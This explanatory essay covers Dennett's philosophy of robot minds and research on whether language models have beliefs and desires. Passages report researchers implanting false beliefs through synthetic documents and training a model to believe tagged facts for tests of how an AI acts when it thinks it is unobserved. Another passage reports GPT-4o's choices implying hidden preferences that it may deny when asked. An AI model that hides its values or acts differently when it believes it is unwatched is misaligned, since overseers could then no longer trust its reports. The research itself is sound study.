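Scassellati (2017), in *MIT Cog*, thinks the project's greatest effect was to revive interest in robots' social skills, which led to today's fields of social robotics and human-robot interaction. At the start of the project, Brooks said he would know the team had succeeded when its graduate students felt bad about switching the robot off (MIT News, *Can a robot teach us how people learn?*, 1994). That would be a sign that they had come to treat Cog as one of them, a choice Putnam thought people would have to make, but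 it would not show that Cog minded being switched off.

### Was Dennett a quietist?

A quietist declines to answer a philosophical question, thinking that nothing important depends on the answer. Dennett's plan for the robot Cog looks quietist. He proposed to build Cog without first deciding whether it could be conscious, and he discussed its pleasures and pains without saying what it would be like to have them. He left it to sceptics to prove that something was missing. In 1978 he had also written that agreement about whether artificial pain is real pain was unlikely and "ultimately unimportant".

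But Dennett thought that scientists should study consciousness, and in *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* he complained that cognitive psychologists had been avoiding it. His own full theory, in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), begins with what people say about their experience. An anthropologist can record everything that villagers believe about a forest god without deciding whether the god exists. Dennett thought that scientists should likewise treat reports of experience as evidence of how things seem to people, and then look for whatever in the brain explains why they seem that way.

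One of Dennett's examples was an illusion in which a red spot flashes on a screen and a green spot flashes nearby a moment later. People report a single spot that moves across and turns green halfway, although the brain can't have detected the green before it appeared. Perhaps the brain delays the experience until it has filled in the middle, or perhaps the experience happens first and the brain then rewrites the memory. Dennett argued that there is no fact about which is right, because there is no single place or moment in the brain at which things become conscious. Many processes work on different versions of events at once, and what a person is conscious of depends on which versions go on to affect what she remembers, says and does. He compared this to a program running on the brain, and concluded that anything running such a program, including a robot, would be conscious in the fullest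 sense.

Dennett also denied that experience has some of the features that philosophers ascribe to it. They use "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, such as the taste of coffee, and often suppose that these qualities are private, impossible to describe and directly known to the person who has them. In "Quining Qualia" (1988), Dennett imagined two coffee tasters who have both stopped enjoying their company's coffee. One says that it tastes the same but he no longer likes it, and the other says that the taste has changed for him. Dennett asked how either could know he was right, since each has to compare today's coffee with a memory that may itself have changed. Tests of their memories and taste buds might help, but then the tasters would no longer be the final authorities on their own experience. Dennett concluded that even the everyday notion behind philosophers' technical accounts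 of qualia is too confused to be worth keeping.

The label therefore fits Dennett's plan for Cog much better than his own views. He set the question aside so that the team could get on with building, but he answered it elsewhere. The team couldn't have set it aside for good either. Dennett mentioned that some members were already wondering what they might one day owe to Cog, and someone who has to decide whether to wipe a robot's memory has reason to ask if it can suffer.

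### Does his theory leave consciousness out?

Searle thought that Dennett had answered the question by changing the subject. In the exchange *John Searle and Daniel Dennett on Consciousness*, Searle writes that the main point of *Consciousness Explained* is to deny that inner mental states exist, and compares the result to a performance of "Hamlet without the Prince of Denmark". A theory can show that the sun only appears to move at sunset. Searle held that no theory can show that pain is only an appearance, because someone who seems to herself to be in pain is in pain.

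Dennett replied that he was denying only a particular account of consciousness, not consciousness itself. He agreed that people seem to have private inner qualities, but said that this doesn't prove they have them. His case is strongest where people can't tell what their own experience is like, as with the coffee tasters and the moving spot, and much weaker for a simple toothache. A woman with a toothache may be unsure whether it is worse than yesterday's, and she may have the wrong theory of what pain is, but it is hard to see how she could be mistaken that something hurts.

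Chalmers made the objection more precise in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995). He called some problems about the mind easy because scientists know what kind of explanation to look for. Examples are how a brain recognises a face, controls an arm or reports on its own states. In each case, someone can describe a mechanism that performs the task. The hard problem is why any of this comes with experience, which someone could describe the whole mechanism and still not know. In a 2019 interview that Commonweal quotes, Chalmers likewise treats intelligence as what a system can do, given its inputs, and subjective experience as something more.

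Dennett compared Chalmers to an imaginary opponent of molecular biology. This person grants that biologists will solve the "easy problems" of explaining growth, reproduction and self-repair, but insists that they will never explain life itself. Hardly anyone today thinks that life needs a further explanation once biologists have explained what living things do, and Dennett expected the hard problem to disappear in the same way. According to *Tackling the hard questions of neuroscience* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2019), he wanted scientists to stop looking only for the events that lead up to consciousness and to ask of those events, "and then what happens?"

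Chalmers answered that the comparison fails. People believed in a special life force because they doubted that a mere mechanism could grow or reproduce. They wanted to explain what living things do, so finding the mechanism was enough. But he argued that we know about experience before we have any theory of what it does. Dennett has to deny this and say that our conviction that experience is something more than what it does is itself a belief that the brain produces and science can explain.

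Drew McDermott, who defends a computational theory, warns in *A Computational Theory of Consciousness* that any such theory will sound like "explaining away", and that even the correct materialist theory probably will too. If so, a reader's feeling that Dennett has left something out is weak evidence against him, because she would have it whether he was right or wrong. Dennett gives her no experiment that would settle the question. The disagreement matters less for robots than one might expect, because Chalmers and Dennett both think that a machine with the right organisation would be conscious. Searle thinks that organisation is not enough.

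### Counterfeit people

In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, Dennett (2019) repeats that a humanlike artificial mind is possible in principle, but argues that nobody should build one. He says the world already has plenty of conscious agents and needs intelligent tools instead, which have no rights and should have no feelings to hurt.

He had once asked his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. He thought this was difficult because a robot has too little to lose. Being locked up would hardly trouble it, and taking it apart wouldn't kill it if someone had kept a copy of its software. In the same way, people who could restore themselves from a weekly backup could risk diving off a high bridge. If a robot can't be punished, it can't make a credible promise. This is a reason to doubt that such a robot would be a responsible person, but it leaves open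 whether the robot could have beliefs, or even pains.

The same essay condemns humanlike touches in software as "false advertising". Dennett wanted operators of powerful systems to earn a licence by showing that they could spot a system's weaknesses. He admitted that they would have to learn to resist the appeal of a system that seems like a person, and that this is uncomfortably close to learning racism.

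By 2023 Dennett's tone was much more urgent. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, Dennett (2023) calls for laws against making or distributing artificial people who can pass as real online. He feared they would destroy the trust that democracy depends on. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes his proposal that manufacturers build in a digital watermark, like the pattern that protects banknotes from copying, with severe penalties for anyone who removes it.

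Some readers thought Dennett had lost the right to complain about counterfeit people. They asked how there could be a counterfeit if a system has beliefs whenever it is useful to treat it as having them. Others replied that Dennett had never said every system with beliefs is a person, and Schliesser (2023) makes the same point in *Counterfeit digital persons*. Persons have whatever properties all systems with beliefs share, but they also have many that a chess computer need not have. Dennett could therefore allow that a chatbot has some beliefs and still object when a company passes it off as a human being.

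The warning is harder to reconcile with Cog. The team gave Cog a face-seeking gaze and hoped that it would come to crave praise, and Brooks wanted his students to feel bad about switching it off. Schliesser recalls Dennett's own observation that people treat a machine as an agent if it has eyes that follow them, even very crude ones. Dennett could point out that nobody who met Cog took it for a human being, and that its human features were meant to help it learn. Conscious Entities' *Consciousness Not Needed* (2019) finds that his thinking had changed in some ways, but that he was still optimistic about what digital machines could do. Big Think's *AI is evolving on its own. Does that make it dangerous?* reports him as saying that people may treat today's systems as slaves because the systems have no feelings. That claim is only about today's systems, so it is consistent with his advice not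 to kick a robot that had states like pain.

The comparison with money is also hard to reconcile with what Dennett wrote in 1994. A forged banknote is a forgery because of who printed it, even if no bank can tell it from a real one. But he had argued that origin makes no such difference to minds, and that a perfect copy of a person would be as conscious as anyone. By his reasoning, an artificial person is a counterfeit only if it lacks something that people have. In 2019 he said that the machines of the day lacked goals of their own and couldn't reflect on their own thinking or be moved by reasons.

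## Do language models have beliefs?

Only something with beliefs can be moved by reasons. News that a flight is full gives a traveller a reason to look for another only if she believes it. Since Dennett said in 2019 that machines couldn't be moved by reasons, researchers have learned to read some of what goes on inside a language model. They can also alter its internal activity and see how its behaviour changes, more precisely than anyone can yet do with a human brain.

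Goldstein and Levinstein use this research to ask whether language models represent the world at all. They take five conditions from rival philosophical theories: an inner state should carry information about the world, help cause what the system does, take part in sensible reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and result from a selection process.

### The board inside the model

In the game Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3 D3", without giving it the rules or describing the board. The model learned to continue the lists with legal moves, although there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all.

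Li's team used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on another network's internal activity. As Othello-GPT processes a list of moves, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations. The probe uses only these numbers to predict whether a particular square is black, white or blank. The researchers train it on known positions and test it on others. Their probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

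The activations therefore carry information about the board, but this is weaker evidence of a representation than it may seem. Anyone who knows the moves and the rules can work out the board. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, a powerful probe might learn the rules during its own training, recover the moves from the activations, and compute the board from them. The model would then have no representation of the board.

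To find out, the researchers edited the activations. Suppose, to simplify, that one number is 1 when a certain square is black and −1 when it is white. The researchers give the model a game that leaves the square black, change the number to −1, and let the model continue. If the model uses the number to keep track of the square, it should now predict moves that would be legal if the square were white; if it doesn't use the number, its predictions will stay the same. Othello-GPT's predictions changed as they should if it used the number, even when the edited board was one that no legal game could produce. Its inner states therefore help cause its moves, as Fodor required of inner symbols.

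Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. When the researchers left all games with one of these openings out of the training data, the model played games with that opening as well as it played the others. This suggests it had learned something general about Othello. But later researchers found that it may choose moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few principles, which looks less like reasoning.

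A better example is a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. At first it memorised the answers to its training questions, so it answered all of them correctly but did badly on new ones. With much more training, it developed a general method that places numbers on a circle and adds them there. It then did well on new questions, and the memorised answers disappeared.

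Structure matters to representation. A map, for example, represents a town partly by matching the distances between places. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, examples that paired shades of red with numerical colour codes. It could then predict the codes for blues, so it had evidently learned how colours relate to one another.

Training counts as the process of selection. Unlike natural selection, which works on random mutations, training adjusts each setting in the direction that reduces errors, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why this difference should matter.

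They conclude that language models meet all five conditions, though they add that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to a small degree. But representing something doesn't require believing it. A novelist can represent her hero as living in Boston without believing that anyone by that name lives there.

### What would make a representation a belief?

An economist can test whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow by offering them a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. This doesn't work with a language model, which can't receive the dollar and might not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They set four standards that such a representation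 can meet to varying degrees.

*Accuracy* means that the marks are mostly right about things the model should know. True beliefs are supposed to explain why a model does well, which mostly false marks couldn't do.

*Coherence* means that the marks are consistent with one another. If the model marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change its mark. Researchers can test this even where they don't know the answer. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't mark both "even" and "odd" as true.

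*Uniformity* means that the model represents truth the same way across subjects, so a method for reading its beliefs about cities also works for its beliefs about numbers or job applicants.

*Use* means that the marks guide the model's output as beliefs should. Suppose someone tells a model that it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers change its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model should give worse advice, such as taking the newspaper.

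A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that it detects truth, because many other properties correlate with truth. In a list of settled facts and falsehoods, the true sentences are also the ones that are easy to confirm online and that most Westerners accept. A probe that picks them out may be detecting any of these properties.

Uniformity is the least convincing of the four criteria as a condition on belief. Herrmann and Levinstein include it mainly because it makes a representation useful to researchers, and they allow that a model that tracked truth in a more piecemeal way would still have beliefs in some sense.

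### Adding the word "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built one of the early truth probes in 2023, and it was very accurate. But Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the test sentences included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance. This happened even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

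Either the model had no representation of truth or the probes had missed it. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give some reason to think that such probes can miss it by looking in the wrong one of a model's many layers. They trained a separate probe on each layer of four models. Their probe takes the activations *h* that a sentence produces, subtracts the average μ, and estimates the probability that the sentence is true:

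*p*(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − μ)).

The numbers in *w* determine how much weight each activation gets, and σ converts the result into a probability. Researchers call *w* a truth direction.

In a Llama model with 32 layers, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" could tell true ones from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4. But from layer 4 to layer 10, the same probes got negated sentences almost exactly backwards. A probe would do this if it had only learned to detect whether the city and the country belong together. It would label the true sentence "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false, because Paris and Australia don't belong together. From the middle layers onward, the probes worked on both kinds of sentence.

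The probes were much less reliable when a model had to work something out, such as whether exactly two of five cities are in Germany or whether a sum with three operations is correct. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when a model is recalling facts. These models therefore fall well short of uniformity, at least as simple probes measure it.

A model may also represent the truth and still give the wrong answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models, trained only to predict text, with versions trained further as assistants. In every model, probes could detect almost perfectly whether negated statements were true. Several base models did not use this information in their answers, and the further training fixed the problem.

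In another task, the models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes could distinguish the two kinds of text, but the models' answers did not, and the further training made the assistants less sensitive to the difference, on average, than the base models. In a pilot test, GPT-5.4 judged at most 7% of its own messages to be AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%.

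A base model fails Herrmann and Levinstein's test of use if it represents a statement as true but answers as if it didn't. It may still have the belief, since people sometimes know things they can't put into words. The case for calling the representation a belief would be stronger if it affected something else the model did, such as how it continued a story.

### Reading a machine's thoughts

Truth probes look for only one kind of attitude. In his paper on propositional interpretability, Chalmers proposes a more ambitious goal, "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of a system's most important propositional attitudes. For an airline's language agent, the log might record that the agent has the goal of getting a traveller to Boston by noon, believes flight 12 is full, and is 70% confident that flight 14 will leave on time.

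No current method can produce such a log. A probe finds only what researchers have trained it to find, so it would miss any thought they hadn't anticipated. Other methods can discover patterns that nobody was looking for, but they usually find single concepts rather than whole propositions.

The log would also have to record degrees of confidence, which philosophers call credences. Researchers estimate them by asking a model how sure it is, by asking it the same question many times and counting the answers, or by reading the probability it assigns to a particular word. Keeling and Street think that researchers mean these reports of confidence literally, but warn that the methods may not measure credences even if models have them. For example, a model that is sure who directed *Fight Club* may still divide its probability between "Fincher" and "David Fincher".

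Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment that gives better evidence of something like credences. Adam Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. The sequence so far determines the correct probability for each hidden state, and the researchers found these probabilities represented in the networks' activations. The networks were tracking how likely each state was, although they had been trained only to predict what came next. But the process was artificial and had only a few hidden states, which makes it much simpler than something like flight schedules.

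### Teaching a model something false

Researchers can also try to give a model a belief and then test how firmly the model holds it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some claims were plausible, such as that a golfer turned down a lucrative new league. Others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

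The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact in a model: stating it persuasively in the model's instructions, editing the network's settings directly, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents that took the fact for granted, along with 40,000 ordinary web texts. They then gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered but nobody mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that it had just been trained on something false, and had another AI argue against the fact over four turns.

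Direct editing worked poorly throughout. Models given the fact in their instructions used it in their tasks but often gave it up under pressure. Models trained on the documents used it and usually defended it, sometimes trying to convince their opponent, though they were less firm about the absurd facts. Thinking for longer made little difference, and one model noted that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

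A standard truth probe classified most of the implanted false facts as true and the facts they had replaced as false. It did so even for models that were given the false fact only in their instructions, and those models readily abandoned it. A probe classifying a claim as true therefore doesn't show that the model is committed to the claim, since the model may only be going along with it.

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, using a smaller model. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones from the invented documents. They missed every false event dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five dated before. Even when a probe catches a falsehood, the model may still believe it, because the probe may have detected a trace of the invented documents' wording, which expressed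 surprise more often than ordinary text does.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to build a single model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its instructions. Safety researchers could use such a model to test how an AI behaves when it believes that nobody is testing it. Sutradhar and Roger trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in the tag, and then gave the model new facts in the tag. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never cited its instructions as the source.

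| Training facts | Responses showing belief in new facts |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 86% |

These figures are for simple questions. When a user pushed back, the model gave in more readily than models trained on documents about that one fact. Sutradhar and Roger also found that when the tag contained a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the original model's activations while it answered, but hardly at all in the trained model's.

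They then rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag, and the scores rose further. As they point out, this makes the scores harder to trust. A witness coached by her lawyer never to mention the coaching will sound more sincere, but that is no reason to believe her. Sutradhar and Roger say that by "believes" they mean only that the model behaves as if it believes. Dennett could count that as belief, but a representationalist would not.

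### It answers, so it knows

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that nobody needs a probe to find out whether ChatGPT has beliefs. Their argument starts from what anyone can observe:

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. If someone asks it for the capital of France, it tells her that it is Paris.
2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers to varied questions on a topic knows things about that topic.
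3. Anything that knows something believes it.

They conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs and, by adding further steps of the same kind, that it also has intentions and goals and is a full cognitive agent. They claim only that each step is a reasonable inference, like the ones people make about one another without examining anyone's neurons. They don't rely on any theory of belief.

They also doubt that looking inside a model could settle the matter. Suppose researchers find a unit in an image classifier that responds most strongly to a picture resembling a dog's snout. The researchers call the picture a snout, but the pixels alone don't represent anything. A reasoner might also follow a rule that nobody could find in her head. For example, a speaker may follow the rules of grammar because other people correct her when she breaks them.

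This warning about labels is fair, but it applies less to the Othello experiment. Li's team changed an internal state they had labelled as representing a black square, and the model's moves changed as they would be expected to if the label were correct. That is a reason to think the label describes something about the model.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. A departures board reliably gives travellers correct answers about many flights, yet it knows nothing. Cappelen and Dever can reply that the board doesn't understand questions. But Searle denied that a program understands questions either, so he would reject the premise. Cappelen and Dever think he would need a good reason to reject such a plain observation, and that the usual reasons, such as that a model has no body or that its words have only borrowed meaning, are weak.

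They also suggest how ChatGPT could have evidence for what it believes. Nobody in the conversation has told it that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, and they argue that it couldn't have learned this by reading its training text, because at that stage it didn't understand English. They propose that it believes this because it is inclined to say it, and that the inclination is evidence, much as a fluent speaker's sense that a sentence sounds wrong is evidence that the sentence is ungrammatical.

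They offer this only as a rough model of one way ChatGPT forms beliefs. It can't be a complete account, because a language model that believed whatever it was inclined to say could never lie. It also fits poorly with Laubrock's base models, which were inclined to give wrong answers about statements even though they represented whether the statements were true.

### Failing when the question changes

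In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend a more cautious conclusion. They use "inflationism" for the view that some ascriptions of mental states to language models are correct, and "deflationism" for the view that none are. They examine two common arguments for deflationism, starting with the observation that models often fail after a small change to a task.

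A tutor who sees a student do well on her arithmetic tests will assume he understands arithmetic. If he then does no better than chance on another teacher's tests, she will suspect he memorised her questions. Language models have made similar mistakes. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models gave this answer even when someone changed the story so that the mother had died, or emphasised that the surgeon was a man.

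Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a system can have an ability and still fail to show it. Models have struggled to count the r's in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also answer familiar-sounding questions too quickly. Many say "two" when someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though the Ark was Noah's. Cappelen and Dever add that aliens with perfect memories would be wrong to conclude that humans have no minds just because humans can't recall what happened 742 days ago.

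These replies work well against the claim that models believe nothing, but less well when someone credits a model with a particular belief. If a story says the surgeon is a man and the model calls him the boy's mother, that is good evidence that the model hasn't taken in what the story says. Slocum and colleagues used the same kind of reasoning when they checked whether a model's false belief about cakes affected its code as well as its recipes.

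How much failure is too much also depends on what belief requires. People usually feel uncomfortable when they find evidence against something they believe. If that discomfort is part of what belief is, a model without it has no beliefs, however consistent its answers are, but if it is only a common feature of human beliefs, its absence doesn't matter.

### "It only predicts the next word"

The other argument appeals to a model's training. If a chatbot says that it is in pain, the many descriptions of pain in its training text can explain why, without supposing that it feels anything. Some deflationists say the same about belief. They argue that a model says Paris is the capital of France because its developers trained it to predict text, and that a belief would add nothing to the explanation.

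Grzankowski and colleagues think the argument is plausible for pain but weaker for belief. An explanation of behaviour makes beliefs unnecessary only if it competes with explanations that involve beliefs. People's behaviour can be explained in terms of nerve cells, but few conclude from this that nobody has beliefs. Predicting the next word can also require reasoning. A model trained to continue text such as "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" may learn to do so by following the logic. Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point about evolution, which favours reproduction but has still produced creatures that keep track of the truth.

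We can also predict very little about what a model will do from the fact that it was trained to predict the next word, because that is equally true of a model that says flight 12 is full and one that says it has seats. But if an airline's AI agent believes that the flight is full, we can expect it to offer another flight, warn a passenger who hopes to change her ticket, and check again after a cancellation.

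Some deflationists argue that language models can't have any mental states because they were trained in the wrong way. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model's text can't come from any representation of the reader's state of mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this claim would be very hard to establish. A model might earn better ratings in its further training by learning to represent what its readers think and want.

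Grzankowski and colleagues therefore defend "modest inflationism". They think it can be legitimate to ascribe beliefs and desires to language models on an undemanding theory such as Fodor's, but they urge much more caution about consciousness. They admit that Fodor's theory may leave out something important about human belief, but a system that satisfied the theory would still have a simpler kind of mental state, which they call "F-belief". A deflationist could accept everything they say about F-belief and object only to calling it a belief.

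### Half-believing

Goldstein and Levinstein consider inconsistency the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs. A small change in wording can lead a model to contradict itself, which makes it hard to say what the model believes.

It can be unclear whether a person believes something, too. In "In-Between Believing" (2001), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that there is often no yes-or-no answer. For example, a man slowly forgetting the surname of someone he knew at college may for a while be unable to produce it when asked, but still able to pick it out of a list. Schwitzgebel thinks that believing something means having a whole pattern of tendencies to act, think and feel in certain ways. Someone with only part of the pattern is in between, and in his view, once we have described which tendencies the person has, there is nothing more to find out about whether they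 believe it.

One model that Slocum and colleagues trained fits this description well. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when they asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. It would be misleading to say simply that this model believed the law or that it didn't.

The comparison with the man who has half forgotten a surname is limited, because he still firmly believes thousands of other things, including that he went to college. If a model's answers on most subjects changed with the wording of the question, it would have no such background of firm beliefs, and it would be more accurate to say that it had no beliefs than to call each of its states "in-between." The experiments with implanted facts suggest that models are not generally like this. The model that had learned the wrong temperature for baking cakes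 kept to it across different tasks and when challenged.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that some of the inconsistency may also be in what models say rather than what they believe. A model that wants to please may agree with one user that a film is a masterpiece and with another that it is dull. This would explain the contradiction without attributing contradictory beliefs to the model, but it assumes that the model wants something.

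Grace Helton has argued that a state counts as a belief only if its holder can revise it in response to strong evidence against it. This might seem to exclude language models, because their settings usually stay fixed once training ends. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do revise their answers within a conversation. If a traveller tells an airline's chatbot that her flight has moved to gate 9, it will direct her there, though it may have forgotten the change in a new conversation. People forget things too, and someone who can't remember her gate number a week later still believed she had the right gate when she walked to it.

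## Do artificial agents have desires of their own?

Researchers can check a model's supposed beliefs against the facts, but they have no list of correct desires, so they have to rely more on what the model does. Someone who wants to be in Boston by noon will book another flight if the first is full, take a train if there are no flights, and turn down a free trip to Chicago. If a system did these things only when someone phrased the request in a certain way, that would be a reason to doubt that it wanted to get to Boston.

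A model's statements about what it wants are weak evidence of its desires. Its training text could explain them, as it could explain a chatbot's talk of pain. Developers may also have trained the model to say that it wants to help, or that it wants nothing, so it could say either regardless of its desires. People can also mislead us about what they want, but we can compare what they say with how they live.

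In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) defines desires as representations of a state to be achieved, or as rankings of such states, which may assign each state a numerical utility. He thinks we have good reason to ascribe desires to a system if we can explain it well as an agent that acts on them. Unlike Dennett, he treats this explanatory success only as evidence that the system has desires.

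### Games and coding tasks

Goldstein and Levinstein look for this kind of evidence in an experiment by Mei and colleagues, who had chatbots play the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. After responding to offers, the GPT-3 version of ChatGPT tended to make higher ones. The GPT-4 version didn't, but after proposing splits it tended to accept a smaller share.

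Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests that the models can take other players into account when planning. But a higher offer has several possible explanations. The model may want money and have learned that low offers fail, it may want fairness, or it may only be making the moves that people usually make.

Coding agents are better evidence, because they pursue a goal through many steps. Goldstein and Levinstein still call the evidence inconclusive. The inconsistency that worried them about models' beliefs is also a problem here, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. An agent's apparent goals may also be a mix of tendencies from its original training, later training and instructions, with no fixed priority among them. For example, an airline's agent might hold back its last seats because its instructions say so, then give one away because a traveller pleads.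 It may be weighing revenue against kindness, as a clerk might, or the two tendencies may operate independently. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest varying the prompts in games to see which strategies persist.

### A party in Smallville

*AI Wellbeing* makes a stronger case, based on agents that store their goals. In 2023, Park and colleagues created a simulated town called Smallville and populated it with language agents. Each agent has an English description of its job, relationships and goals, and a record of what it observes. A language model rates these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for each day, which the agent can revise. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans.

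Most of the main theories of desire give good grounds for saying that this agent wants to hold a party. On the action-based theory, it wants a party because it is disposed to do what would bring about a successful one, given what it has observed. An interpretivist can add that little besides this goal connects its many conversations. Some philosophers think that desires also direct attention, and Smallville's software uses an agent's goals to determine whether a new observation deserves attention. For a representationalist like Fodor, the desire is the stored sentence that states the goal, since that sentence has a meaning and affects what the agent does.

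Defenders of each theory could still deny that the agent has desires. On the action-based theory, much depends on how far the agent's disposition extends, for example whether it would find another venue if the café closed, or stop pursuing its goal if someone reworded it. An interpretivist might find it simpler to say that the model is writing the part of a party planner, as a novelist would. A representationalist who agrees with Searle will say that the stored sentence means something only to people who read it. Functionalists who define desire by how human psychology works can exclude the agent.

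The strongest objection to the view that artificial agents have desires comes from the hedonic theory, on which wanting a party means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that there will be one. *AI Wellbeing* replies that someone might act from a moral desire to do her duty without feeling any pleasure, and that we could know that visiting aliens had desires while remaining unsure whether they felt anything. A hedonic theorist can answer that the aliens' behaviour would be evidence of feelings as well as desires. But the reply shows that it at least seems possible to want something without enjoying the thought of it.

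*AI Wellbeing* does not extend its argument to language models on their own, because it is unclear whether their desires are stable enough to make them agents.

### One aim for every conversation

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, proposes that a chatbot has one stable desire. He starts from Dennett's theory and a conversation with ChatGPT 3.5 about the novelist Balzac. He asked which town Sally should visit to see where Balzac, her favourite author, was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. Frankish thinks that nobody could have predicted its answers without ascribing to it the belief that Balzac was married there.

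It is hard to say what desire leads a chatbot to answer. Dennett's method is to ascribe the desires that a system ought to have, given its needs. Frankish can't see what need a chatbot would meet by informing or comforting anyone, so he denies that it wants to do either. But a chess computer has no needs, and the simplest desire that explains its moves is to play chess. Frankish suggests that a chatbot similarly wants to play "the chat game", in which a good move is a reply that is informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A user can change the rules for one session by asking for fiction or verse, for example. He concludes that language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but only one goal.

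This explains how a chatbot can switch from poetry to tax law without seeming to change what it wants. But Frankish's reasoning limits the proposal to systems that only talk. He ascribes more desires to people because their talk is part of a much wider pattern of behaviour. A language agent that compares fares, buys a ticket and claims a refund after a cancellation shows some of this wider behaviour, and a desire to make good moves in conversation would explain little of it.

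### Ranking states of the world

Other researchers have looked for desires in List's second sense, as rankings. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which state of the world they would prefer. They told the models to reply only "A" or "B", and presented each pair in both orders because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

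A model doesn't always give the same answer, so they treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with an average μ and a variance σ², which measures its spread. The probability that the model chooses A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)].

The function Φ converts the result into a probability, and a result of 0 gives 50%. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 1.2 with a variance of 0.36, and a goldfish has an average of 0.2 with a variance of 0.64. The averages differ by 1 and the square root of the summed variances is also 1, so the model should choose the parrot with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time. If the averages differed by only 0.5, it should choose the parrot about 69% of the time.

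Mazeika and colleagues chose the utility averages and variances that best fitted each model's answers. The fit was better for larger models, and circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

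Some of the preferences implied by models' choices conflict with what the models say about themselves. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such preferences when asked directly. They conclude that its choices reveal hidden values. However, the choices are also only words, since the model types a letter to pick an option and nobody carries it out.

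It therefore matters whether the rankings predict other behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes research in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. We would expect someone who badly wanted an outcome to work harder for it.

### Do the preferences hold up?

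Forcing a model to choose between options can make it appear to have preferences it doesn't have. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a test that adds the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends / Cannot Decide", so that a model with no preference doesn't have to favor one option.

Critics also object that a model's preferences shift with the wording of the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), researchers asked a Llama model which of two countries it preferred and had it answer in different forms, including a news article, a Reddit post and a school essay. Changing the form shifted its preferences far more than paraphrasing the instructions did. People also express different opinions in an essay than in an online argument, but they usually have a view of their own that they can return to. If a model's ranking of countries depends entirely on what it is writing, we have little reason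 to call any one ranking its preference.

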